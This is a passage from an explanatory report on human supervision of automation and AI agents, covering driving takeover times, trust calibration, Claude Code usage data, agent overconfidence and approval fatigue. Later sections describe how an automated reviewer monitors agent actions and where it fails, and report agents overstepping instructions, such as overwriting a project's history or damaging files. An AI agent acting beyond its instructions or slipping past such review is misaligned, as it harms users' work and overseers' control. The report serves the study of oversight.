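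Studies that changed one thing and kept the rest the same give the most reliable evidence about causes. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences.

| Change | Effect on takeover time | Studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More time available | 1.35 seconds longer | Six or more |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer | Five or fewer |
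| Other traffic present | 0.49 seconds longer | Five or fewer |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | 0.29 seconds longer | Six or more |
| Driver can anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds shorter | Five or fewer |
| A request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds shorter | Six or more |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter | Six or more |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds shorter | Five or fewer |

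Drivers who had more time to take over used more of it, perhaps to look around before acting, so a long takeover time is not always a bad sign. A driver who is slow because they are holding a phone is in a worse position. Regulation 157 can do little about this, because the car can switch off its own screens but not the driver's phone.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, also found that warnings shortened takeover time. But it linked urgent requests to longer takeover times and heavier traffic to shorter ones, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues' result on urgency is more convincing because it held in comparisons both within and between studies, and because the newer review also found that drivers took over more slowly when they had more time. Both findings on traffic rest on less evidence.

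The newer review also linked faster takeovers to harder braking and steering, less steady lane position and somewhat more crashes. Emergencies could cause both the fast takeovers and the crashes, so this does not prove that taking over quickly is harmful. Still, designing only for faster takeovers may not make driving safer.

Averages are a poor basis for a time limit. In Zhang and colleagues' data, conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers. With the 60-second countdown, the average was nearly 20 seconds and the standard deviation was 9.3, so some people took much longer than average. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that collisions are outliers, which an average hides. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Someone two hours into a dull motorway journey may well respond more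 slowly than a volunteer in a laboratory.

### Losing skill and losing track

People who have been watching automation can also take over badly because they are out of practice. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), makes this argument about industrial plants. Experienced operators can change a process's output smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automatic system may perform like a beginner when it fails.

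Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for unusual actions and more skill than normal operation does. When designers automate everything they can, people are left with the tasks that were too hard to automate. Operators therefore lose the practice that easier tasks gave them but still have to handle the difficult ones.

Researchers call people's reduced ability to take over from automation the out-of-the-loop problem. It comes partly from lost skill, but people who keep their skills can also lose track of what is happening. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), using a navigation task that an expert system helped people perform. When the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with poorer situation awareness, meaning people's grasp of what was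 going on around them. How much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

These two losses need different remedies. Practice restores skill, so the woman's son could restart the boiler by hand once each autumn. But he still would not know what the agent had already tried that evening. To know that, he needs a good summary or some part in the work before it goes wrong.

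Later driving research suggests that the problem is sometimes smaller than these arguments imply. Reading or watching something hands-free delayed takeover by about 0.3 seconds on average, and drivers who had taken over once before responded a full second faster. But unlike Bainbridge's operators, most drivers still drive by hand every week. People can also respond quickly without much understanding, so the driving results are better evidence that they can respond promptly than that they know what to do.

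### Why a house or a computer is different

A car's fallback can be to stop, which may not be safe in a motorway lane but is usually safer than carrying on without a driver. Heating for a frail person can't safely stop, because a cold house would endanger them. Its fallback has to be a simpler way of continuing, such as a thermostat that holds the bedroom at 18 degrees without the agent.

Stopping to wait for a person works for most computer tasks, if the agent picks the right moment. Suppose an agent is moving a hotel booking to another date. If it cancels the old room and then needs the user's help to book the new one, the user may end up with no room. If it books the new room first and then gets no reply, the user has two rooms, which is easier to fix while free cancellation lasts. An agent should therefore order its work so that the steps most likely to need a person come when waiting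 does little harm.

The driver is also in the car, which can check that the seat belt is fastened. A house has no equivalent check, and the resident may be on a flight, so the agent needs a second person to contact and a fallback that can last for hours. However, it can usually wait longer for an answer. The son has an hour or two to respond to a failing boiler, and few computer tasks need an answer within ten seconds, although login codes and reserved seats can expire in a few minutes.

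Drivers who take back control from an automated car can learn a lot about their situation by looking through the windscreen, but someone who takes over an agent's half-finished tax return sees only the current page, not the choices the agent made over the previous forty minutes. Experiments on driving therefore probably understate how much a computer user needs a summary. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to office workers who monitor AI agents and step in when something goes wrong. They have to work out what the agent has done as well as remember how to do the work themselves.

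### Giving control back

An agent may have no record of what a person did while in control, so NASA's engineers in the 1990s kept the robot's monitoring running during that time. Kortenkamp and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot that has to pick up a light and put it in a pouch. A human takes over for the pick-up but commands the wrong arm, which grasps a fire extinguisher. The software checks for a grasp by the left arm, so it does not mark the step as done. The human notices, picks up the light with the left arm and gives control back, and the robot puts the light away.

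The right arm is still holding the extinguisher. The robot has a record of this because the programmers made it check the other arms with a camera whenever a human performs a grasp, so it can put the extinguisher away when the human tells it to empty that arm. The check worked because somebody had foreseen that a person might use the wrong arm, but a designer will not foresee everything people do in a kitchen.

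Checking everything after each human turn would take too long, so the robot checked only what the human's actions were likely to have changed. *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, by Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues, describes a later system in which a real robot arm looked for an object just before using it if the recorded position was old or an operation had just failed. The screen listed who was responsible for each step, with the predicted and actual results side by side. The 1997 paper also proposed that people be able to tell the robot about changes that no sensor could detect.

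Comparing predictions with results would suit a house well. Suppose that during the evening a resident opened a window that has no sensor. The agent resumes the heating and predicts that the room will warm by one degree in half an hour. If it warms by only 0.2 degrees, the agent could ask whether a window is open before it wastes heat all night. Following people with a camera is acceptable on a space station but not in most bedrooms, and this method needs less surveillance.

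### How long an override should last

A resident who turns the thermostat down from 21 degrees to 18 at seven in the evening has not specified how long the change should last. They may be too warm after cooking, or they may think 21 is always too high. If the agent returns the setting to 21 after an hour, a resident who was warm from cooking may be content, but one who always finds 21 too high will feel overruled. If the agent leaves it at 18 indefinitely, the resident who was cooking will wake up cold.

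A sensible default is to keep the resident's change until the agent would have altered the temperature for another reason, such as bedtime. The thermostat should display the end time, for example "18 degrees until 10.30", and let the resident extend it with one press. If the resident makes the same change on several evenings, the agent can ask whether to make it permanent. The boost button in Alan's heating trial avoided uncertainty about how long a change would last because each boost had a fixed duration.

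How long an override should last also depends on what happens if everyone forgets about it. An override that turns on a portable heater should end soon, because a forgotten heater can start a fire. An override that keeps the lights off in a baby's room should last until someone ends it, even if a motion sensor keeps detecting a parent. In the frail woman's bedroom, the agent could accept a lower temperature for as long as she likes, but warn her son if the temperature falls below a limit she and he had agreed on.

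Switching off an automation is a stronger instruction than overriding one of its actions. A resident who switches off the heating schedule, rather than just turning down the heating tonight, withdraws the agent's authority to run it. The schedule should then stay off until someone turns it back on, even after a software update or a power cut. Under Regulation 157, lane keeping is similarly off by default each time the driver starts the car and becomes active only through a deliberate action.

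Under this rule, someone who switches off the schedule in April may forget by October that it is off and come home to a cold house. The agent can send a reminder on the first cold day and leave the decision to the resident. A separate frost setting can protect the pipes in the meantime, provided the resident knows that it stays on.

### Taking over from a browser agent

Some agents that operate a web browser let the user take over to log in or pay. The robot engineers' remedy of watching the human is a problem here, because the agent captures passwords and card numbers it does not need. It should stop recording during the user's turn and check the result afterward, for example by confirming after a login that the account page has loaded and belongs to the right person.

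An agent needs to take more care when it hands over control for a payment. Suppose it has chosen the 9.40 train and hands over the browser so the user can pay. The user switches to a cheaper train at 10.15, pays and gives control back. If the agent continues with its original plan, it will put 9.40 in the calendar and email the wrong time to a colleague. If it can't tell whether the payment went through, it may buy a second ticket. The agent should read the confirmation page before doing anything else, and ask the user if there isn't one.

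When the user takes over to log in, this also changes what the agent can do afterwards. Before the login, the agent could only browse the shop, but now it may be able to order goods with a saved card, even though the user only meant to let it check a delivery date. The user should therefore be able to hand back only part of the task, for example by asking the agent to find the delivery date and then stop. The 1997 robot software allowed something similar. People could approve one action at a time or let the robot finish the rest, and the designers wanted people to be able to add stopping points.

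If a user takes control and then does nothing, the agent shouldn't assume they have handed it back. Someone who takes over at a login page may be looking for a password or may have gone to lunch. The agent can send a reminder when the page is about to expire, and then leave the task where it is.

### Mode confusion

Handing control over and taking it back both depend on people knowing who is in control and what the system is set to do. Mode confusion occurs when someone is wrong about which mode a system is in, so that an ordinary action has an effect they did not intend. Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg as a possible case, in which the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 140 knots, an aircraft descending at that angle loses only about 800 feet per minute, so the crew would have set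 a descent about four times as fast as they meant to.

A thermostat can produce a mild version of the same error. Pressing the down arrow might change tonight's temperature in one mode and every night's in another. A resident who confuses the two modes gets the right temperature at first and discovers the mistake days later, when it is hard to identify the button press as the cause. The thermostat should therefore show how long the new setting will last when the resident presses the arrow.

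Regulation 157 requires a constant signal near the driver's line of sight while the system is active, and the signal must change when a transition demand begins. When the driver switches the system off, the car must not switch to a lesser form of continuous steering or speed control, because drivers might feel it still steering and assume it was still driving itself. The draft global rules also required immediate feedback on whether an attempt to activate a feature had succeeded, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Similarly, a smart lock's app should show "locked" when the bolt has moved, not when the phone has sent the command.

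### A short test of a handover

A household can test a home or computer agent's handovers before relying on them, starting with a task where failure is harmless:

- Ignore the agent's request for help. Would the state it leaves things in be safe until morning?
- Accept the request from somewhere too far away to do the job. Does the agent find this out, or does it simply stop looking after the task?
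- Take over, change something the agent did not plan for, and give control back. Does it notice before its next action?
- Ask someone who was out of the room who is in control now and when that will change. Can they answer from the display?

A lamp that fails all four tests is only a nuisance. An agent that buys things should pass the third test before it gets access to a payment card, and an agent that heats a frail person's bedroom should pass the first before winter.

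## How people decide how much to trust automation

Residents can't check every decision an agent makes about their home, so they have to trust some of them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) draws on research about trust between people to explain how people trust machines.

Lee and See propose that trust can rest on what the automation does (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). A resident may trust a heating agent because the house has been warm every morning for a month, because they know it starts earlier on colder nights, or because they believe the company designed it for comfort rather than to sell electricity. A resident who knows how the agent works has a better chance of predicting what it will do in the first hard frost than one who has only seen it keep the house warm in October. Lee and See expect trust to be more stable when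 it has several bases.

New owners often have to base their trust on a machine's purpose, because they have read the packaging but not yet seen the machine perform. In a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray with a simulated pasteurisation plant, operators' trust seemed to begin as faith in the machine and only later to depend on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. FORRT's atlas of replications lists this as a failed replication in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*. Trust probably develops in no fixed order, and Lee and See had already suggested that its development depends on what information people have.

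Besides calibration, Lee and See wanted trust to have good resolution and specificity. Resolution is how well trust distinguishes good performance from bad. It is poor if an agent improves from being right half the time to nearly always, but a resident's trust rises only from 6 to 7 out of 10. Specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions and moments. A resident might trust the agent with the heating but not the music, and trust it less in the week the clocks change. People can be this specific. In the plant experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

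### Trust compared with self-confidence

People also compare the automation with doing the job themselves. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this comparison in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators could replace each of three automatic controllers with manual control. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four of the experiments. The plant developed faults, and operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

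Operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust in the automation exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse was true. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, say more cautiously that people who are more confident in themselves will often forgo the automation. So if two residents both trust a heating agent at 6 out of 10, the one who rates their own ability at 8 will probably set the heating by hand, while the one who rates it at 3 will probably leave it to the agent.

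Lee's statistical model combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's general leaning towards manual or automatic control. It accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. Some of that fit may come from inertia, because the model covers behaviour over time and people tend to stay with the kind of control they are already using.

A similar pattern appears with current AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own first answer, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. This was an exploratory analysis, and the confident people may often have been right to reject the AI's answer.

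People's confidence in themselves can be as badly calibrated as their trust in automation. Lee and See describe an experiment in which the automation copied participants' own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, yet participants had more confidence in themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely too little on AI advice. A resident deciding whether to delegate the heating therefore needs to know how often they forget to turn it down, but few people keep track of this.

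### How trust builds, falls and recovers

Hoff and Bashir's *Trust in automation* (2015) reviewed 127 studies and divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust comes from the person's own traits, such as a general liking for gadgets. Situational trust depends on circumstances, so a parent holding a crying baby may leave more to the agent than usual. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, including how it has behaved.

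People's disposition to trust matters most at the start, when they have little other information. A trusting disposition does not necessarily make people careless. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others.

Lee's first plant experiment showed that a fault affects trust over several trials. Trust falls after a temporary fault and then gradually recovers. After a permanent fault, it keeps falling until operators understand the fault and find a way to work around it. A fault's predictability can matter more than its size, since small faults with unpredictable results have reduced trust more than large constant errors. For example, if a thermostat always heats the room two degrees too much, the resident can set it two degrees lower, but they can't compensate for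 an error that changes each evening.

A simple learning rule explains why one failure can undo many successes. In the model in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), people adjust their trust in proportion to their surprise, which is the difference between the result and what they expected. Suppose a resident expects the agent to be right 90% of the time. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a success is a surprise of 0.1 and a failure is a surprise of −0.9. If the resident learns at the same rate from both, one failure lowers trust about as much as nine successes raise it. An agent that really is right 90% of the time averages nine successes for every failure, so trust stays roughly where it should be, and the sharp drop after a failure is not necessarily an overreaction.

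Memory can distort people's trust in automation. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) treats trust as ordinary learning, in which recent and frequent experiences count most. Each memory's weight falls as a power of the time since the event. If the weight is one divided by the square root of the number of days, an event yesterday has a weight of 1 and an event 100 days ago has a weight of 0.1. One failure yesterday would then count as much as ten successes 100 days ago. This could make people too distrustful of features they seldom use, such as a holiday security mode.

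Trust also affects what evidence people see. A resident who stops using the agent no longer sees its work, and will not notice if an update fixes the fault. Lee and See suggest this is one reason operators' trust did not fully recover when the automation's reliability improved. Two neighbours who start with almost the same trust can end up with very different levels of it because only one of them tries the agent. An agent could keep a record of what it would have done while the resident was in control, so the resident could judge the agent without depending on it.

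People who trust automation highly can also miss evidence of its faults. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators more often checked the controllers they distrusted, so faults in trusted ones were more likely to go unnoticed. When a navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In experiments, people who had only the automation to monitor detected almost all its failures, but people with several tasks missed many. Giving them back manual control for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures.

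Sometimes watching closely is not enough because people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss hard questions about physics, probability and logic with a language model. The model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

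People tended to rely heavily on the model from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Five conversations are few, and the questions were hard enough that another group averaged only 47% on them. Still, people can notice some mistakes much sooner than others. A resident sees at once that the wrong lamp is on, but may not discover a wrong deduction on a tax return for a year, if ever.

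### Measuring calibration in one home

Suppose an agent is right on 95% of lighting decisions and 60% of music choices. In one month, the resident faces 100 decisions of each kind and leaves 80 of each to the agent, regardless of which ones it is likely to get right. The resident believes the agent is right about 78% of the time.

That belief is almost exactly correct for the system as a whole, since the average of 95 and 60 is 77.5, but it is 17 points too low for the lights and 18 points too high for the music. The resident's trust therefore lacks specificity. A researcher who asked a single question about the agent would miss this and find the trust well calibrated, because the errors appear only when each task is counted separately.

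| What happened | Lights | Music |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resident left it to the agent, which was right | 76 | 48 |
| Resident left it to the agent, which was wrong | 4 | 32 |
| Resident decided, but the agent would have been right | 19 | 12 |
| Resident decided, and the agent would have been wrong | 1 | 8 |

To judge whether the resident should delegate less, the researcher also needs to know how well the resident does alone. Suppose the resident would get 90% of the lighting and 85% of the music right. Over 100 decisions of each kind, delegating 80% gives 94 good lighting decisions and 65 good music choices, or 159 out of 200. Doing everything by hand would give 175, and leaving all the lighting but none of the music to the agent would give 180. The resident gets worse results with the agent than without it, despite estimating its overall ability accurately. Equal delegation might still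 be worthwhile for someone who values the time saved and doesn't much mind poor music choices.

The bottom half of the table is hard to fill in for a real home, because the agent has to log what it would have done and somebody has to judge whether a piece of music would have been right.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers rarely collect all of this. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched more than 1,000 papers for experiments that compared people's trust with a system's actual ability and tried to make the two match. They found 96, all run online or in laboratories, so there was little direct evidence about how people calibrate their trust over months in their own homes.

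Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, and others observe whether people use it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlation between reported trust and use and found that it was quite low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Lee's good results are compatible with this because he followed how each operator's choices changed over time, whereas a correlation across people compares individuals who differ in self-confidence and may mean different things by a trust rating of 7 out of 10.

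People's behaviour can also be a misleading measure of their trust. Lee and See point out that people sometimes lack the time to switch on automation they trust, or use automation they distrust only to learn how it behaves. Records of chatbot conversations have a similar limit because they show what users say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes. A better method would be to ask people how often they expect the agent to be right on a particular task, observe what they leave to it, and compare both with its results.

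### What experienced Claude Code users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides behavioural evidence from real work, on a larger scale than laboratory studies can achieve. It covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can switch to full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without approval for each action.

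Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks something, or the user stops it.

The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. The growth was smooth, with no jump at each new model release, so Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

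Anthropic interprets the figures as showing that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In its account, new users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its interpretation of the figures is plausible, but several other explanations also fit them.

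One explanation is that the people who keep using Claude Code differ from those who quit. Suppose 20 of 100 new users turn on auto-approval from the start and the other 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 quit, 20 of the remaining 50 users have auto-approval on, so the share doubles to 40% although nobody has changed their behaviour. This effect is likely to be strong here, because the data include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic could test this explanation by following the same people from their first session.

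Habit and impatience could also explain the rise in auto-approval. By default, users approve each action themselves, so new users who change the setting can only give the agent more autonomy. Anthropic acknowledges that some may be adjusting the product to their taste. Someone tired of pressing "yes" might turn on auto-approval without trusting the agent any more. Anthropic's data from other companies' agents suggest that practicality also plays a part. People were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, where approving every step would take much longer.

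The switch to auto-approval might explain why interruptions increase, though habit does not. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't. If auto-approved turns rise from 20% to 40% of the total, interruptions rise from 5% to 9% even if no one gets better at supervising. With rates of 3% and 13%, interruptions would rise only to 7%, leaving half of the increase unexplained. Anthropic could settle this by reporting how often new and experienced users interrupt when both are using auto-approval.

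Many interruptions had purposes other than correcting the agent. In a sample of 500,000, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also take on harder work, which needs more input from them. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Frequent intervention alone is therefore not a measure of skill.

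The figures are evidence against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention, but much weaker evidence that these users catch the mistakes that matter, because the study does not count harmful actions that nobody interrupted. Programmers are also unusually well placed to calibrate their trust, because they can run the code to see whether it works and they get a lot of practice. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

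Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. But 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and complex tasks involve more such choices whether or not the agent can tell when it is likely to fail. Anthropic also warns that the agent may be asking at the wrong moments. A better test would be whether, among equally difficult tasks, the agent asks more often on the ones it would otherwise get wrong.

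### Does it help when an agent states its confidence?

People would find it much easier to decide how much to trust an agent if it could accurately state its chance of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether agents can do this, using 100 difficult programming tasks and three models from late 2025. After one agent wrote a solution, a second agent running on the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct.

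| Model | Solutions that worked | Average estimate | Chance that a success got a higher estimate than a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |

The last column measures discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures. A coin toss would score 0.5, so the estimates were nearly useless for choosing which solutions to check, as well as being far too high. Estimates made before any work began tended to discriminate slightly better, perhaps because seeing a plausible solution reassured the reviewer, though the differences could be due to chance. Using all three models didn't help much either. Their predictions before the work started matched on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

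Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. In one case, a small, tidy change failed after an ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the change 25%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so a simple statistical correction would have worked better.

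*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that newer models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination, the degree to which a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on a broader set of assistant tasks, where some of the most recent models did worse. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its stated confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check.

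*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a discrimination score pooled across tasks can exaggerate an agent's foresight, because it also reflects differences in task difficulty and in how far the agent has got. An agent that reports lower confidence on hard tasks will score well even if it can't tell which of two equally hard tasks it is about to fail.

People can learn to correct for an AI that consistently overstates its confidence. Li and Steyvers showed 200 people only an AI's stated confidence, asked them to judge whether it was right, and told them the answer after each of 50 rounds. Among people given an overconfident AI, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with a well-calibrated one. People had more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of that group failed to learn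 the pattern.

This is less reassuring for users of real agents, because the AI's confidence in the experiment separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's confidence estimates, however, clustered near 100% whether or not its solution worked, so practice would not teach users to tell its successes from its failures. Users may also wait weeks to find out whether an agent was right.

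People may not pay much attention to an AI's stated confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on people and AI answering questions together, stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, and its influence depended substantially on the quality of the AI's explanation. But in experiments with 301 people described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at spotting the wrong ones. Earlier research cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* found explanations more useful when they revealed where and why the AI might fail. For example, a music agent could tell a resident that it has never chosen songs for a party in their house, which would help more than a paragraph about its reasoning.

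Lee and See recommended showing people the automation's past performance and how it varies with the situation. For the agent in the worked example, the display might read "lights: right 57 times out of 60; music: right 36 times out of 60". A resident could act on these counts without having to interpret a percentage the agent gave itself. The counts have to come from the resident's own judgements, though, because a song may go unskipped only because nobody was in the room.

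## Approvals, previews and other means of supervising an agent

A designer has eight main ways to let people supervise an agent, and most products combine several.

| Means | What the person sees | What it costs | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of each action | A prompt before every action | An interruption each time | People stop reading the prompts |
| Approval of a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Reading and thinking before work starts | A plausible plan hides a mistake, or the agent carries out a good plan badly |
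| Standing permissions | A settings page | Writing and revising the rules | The rules are too broad, or put off the decision |
| Automated review | Nothing, unless the reviewer blocks an action | Computing time, and some safe actions blocked | The reviewer misses a dangerous action that nobody else is checking |
| Live view with a stop button | The agent at work | Constant attention | The person looks away, or stops it too late |
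| Undo | A way to reverse a finished action | Keeping copies of the earlier state | Nobody notices the mistake, or its effects are permanent |
| Activity log | A list of past actions | Time to read it | People read it too late, or look at the wrong entries |
| Trust cue | A warning when the person seems to rely on the agent too much or too little | Estimating how well the agent and the person each do the task | A wrong estimate produces bad advice |

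### Approval fatigue and the August 2026 experiment

Requiring a person to approve every action is a safeguard only if they read the prompts, and people who see a lot of prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts out of habit or tiredness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. Some reports involved both.

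Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people review permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, which uses a language model to review the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

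Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of this, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They stopped only six commands that the automated reviewer allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total blocked only slightly, to 943 commands, or 89.6%.

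Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans on 14 August. In October the company announced that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks bypassed. For those users, auto mode added a check.

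### How far to trust the result

The testers had no work of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. A programmer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. To match the automated reviewer, people would have to catch dangerous commands in their own work about six and a half times as often as the testers did.

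Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% rates come from different people. If hasty testers got through more prompts before the dangerous one appeared, their haste could account for some of the fall. Anthropic could control for this by placing the dangerous prompt at a random position and comparing only testers who completed equally long sessions.

Real mistakes are also less obvious than the planted commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In the cases it missed, the reviewer usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took a request to clean up a set of code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

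Anthropic makes the automated reviewer and benefits commercially when people let agents run for longer, so an independent replication would be valuable. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepted that automated review is better than constant approval but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

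Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because people were not assigned to a mode at random, and some may use manual approval because their work is risky.

People do somewhat better when dangerous requests are common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Those with a conventional prompt refused only 45% of the unsafe ones. Anthropic's testers did worse, but the tasks were different, so the rarity of dangerous requests may not be the only reason.

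### Safe actions wrongly blocked

An automated reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100% in the August experiment, so the 89% means little without the rate at which auto mode blocks safe actions, which the experiment did not measure. In Anthropic's earlier test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. A fast first check flagged 8.5% of the safe actions, and a slower second check cleared most of them. But the second check also cleared some dangerous actions, raising the miss rate on the 52 real mistakes from 6.6% to 17%.

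*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, found a higher rate, with auto mode blocking a necessary command in 3.9% of 102 safe tasks. Wu and colleagues used another company's model as the reviewer and designed each safe task to look identical to a dangerous one. They also counted tasks rather than single actions, so their figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

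A wrongly blocked action usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If 0.4% of safe actions are wrongly blocked, a job with 250 safe actions would have one blocked on average.

Automated review could also choose which actions a person sees. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. An automated reviewer that catches 89% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the safe ones would block about nine dangerous actions and 40 safe ones. If it sent these actions to a person instead of blocking them, the person would see 49 prompts rather than 10,000, and nearly one in five would be dangerous. That is much more manageable, but people may still approve many of the dangerous actions.

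### Rules set in advance

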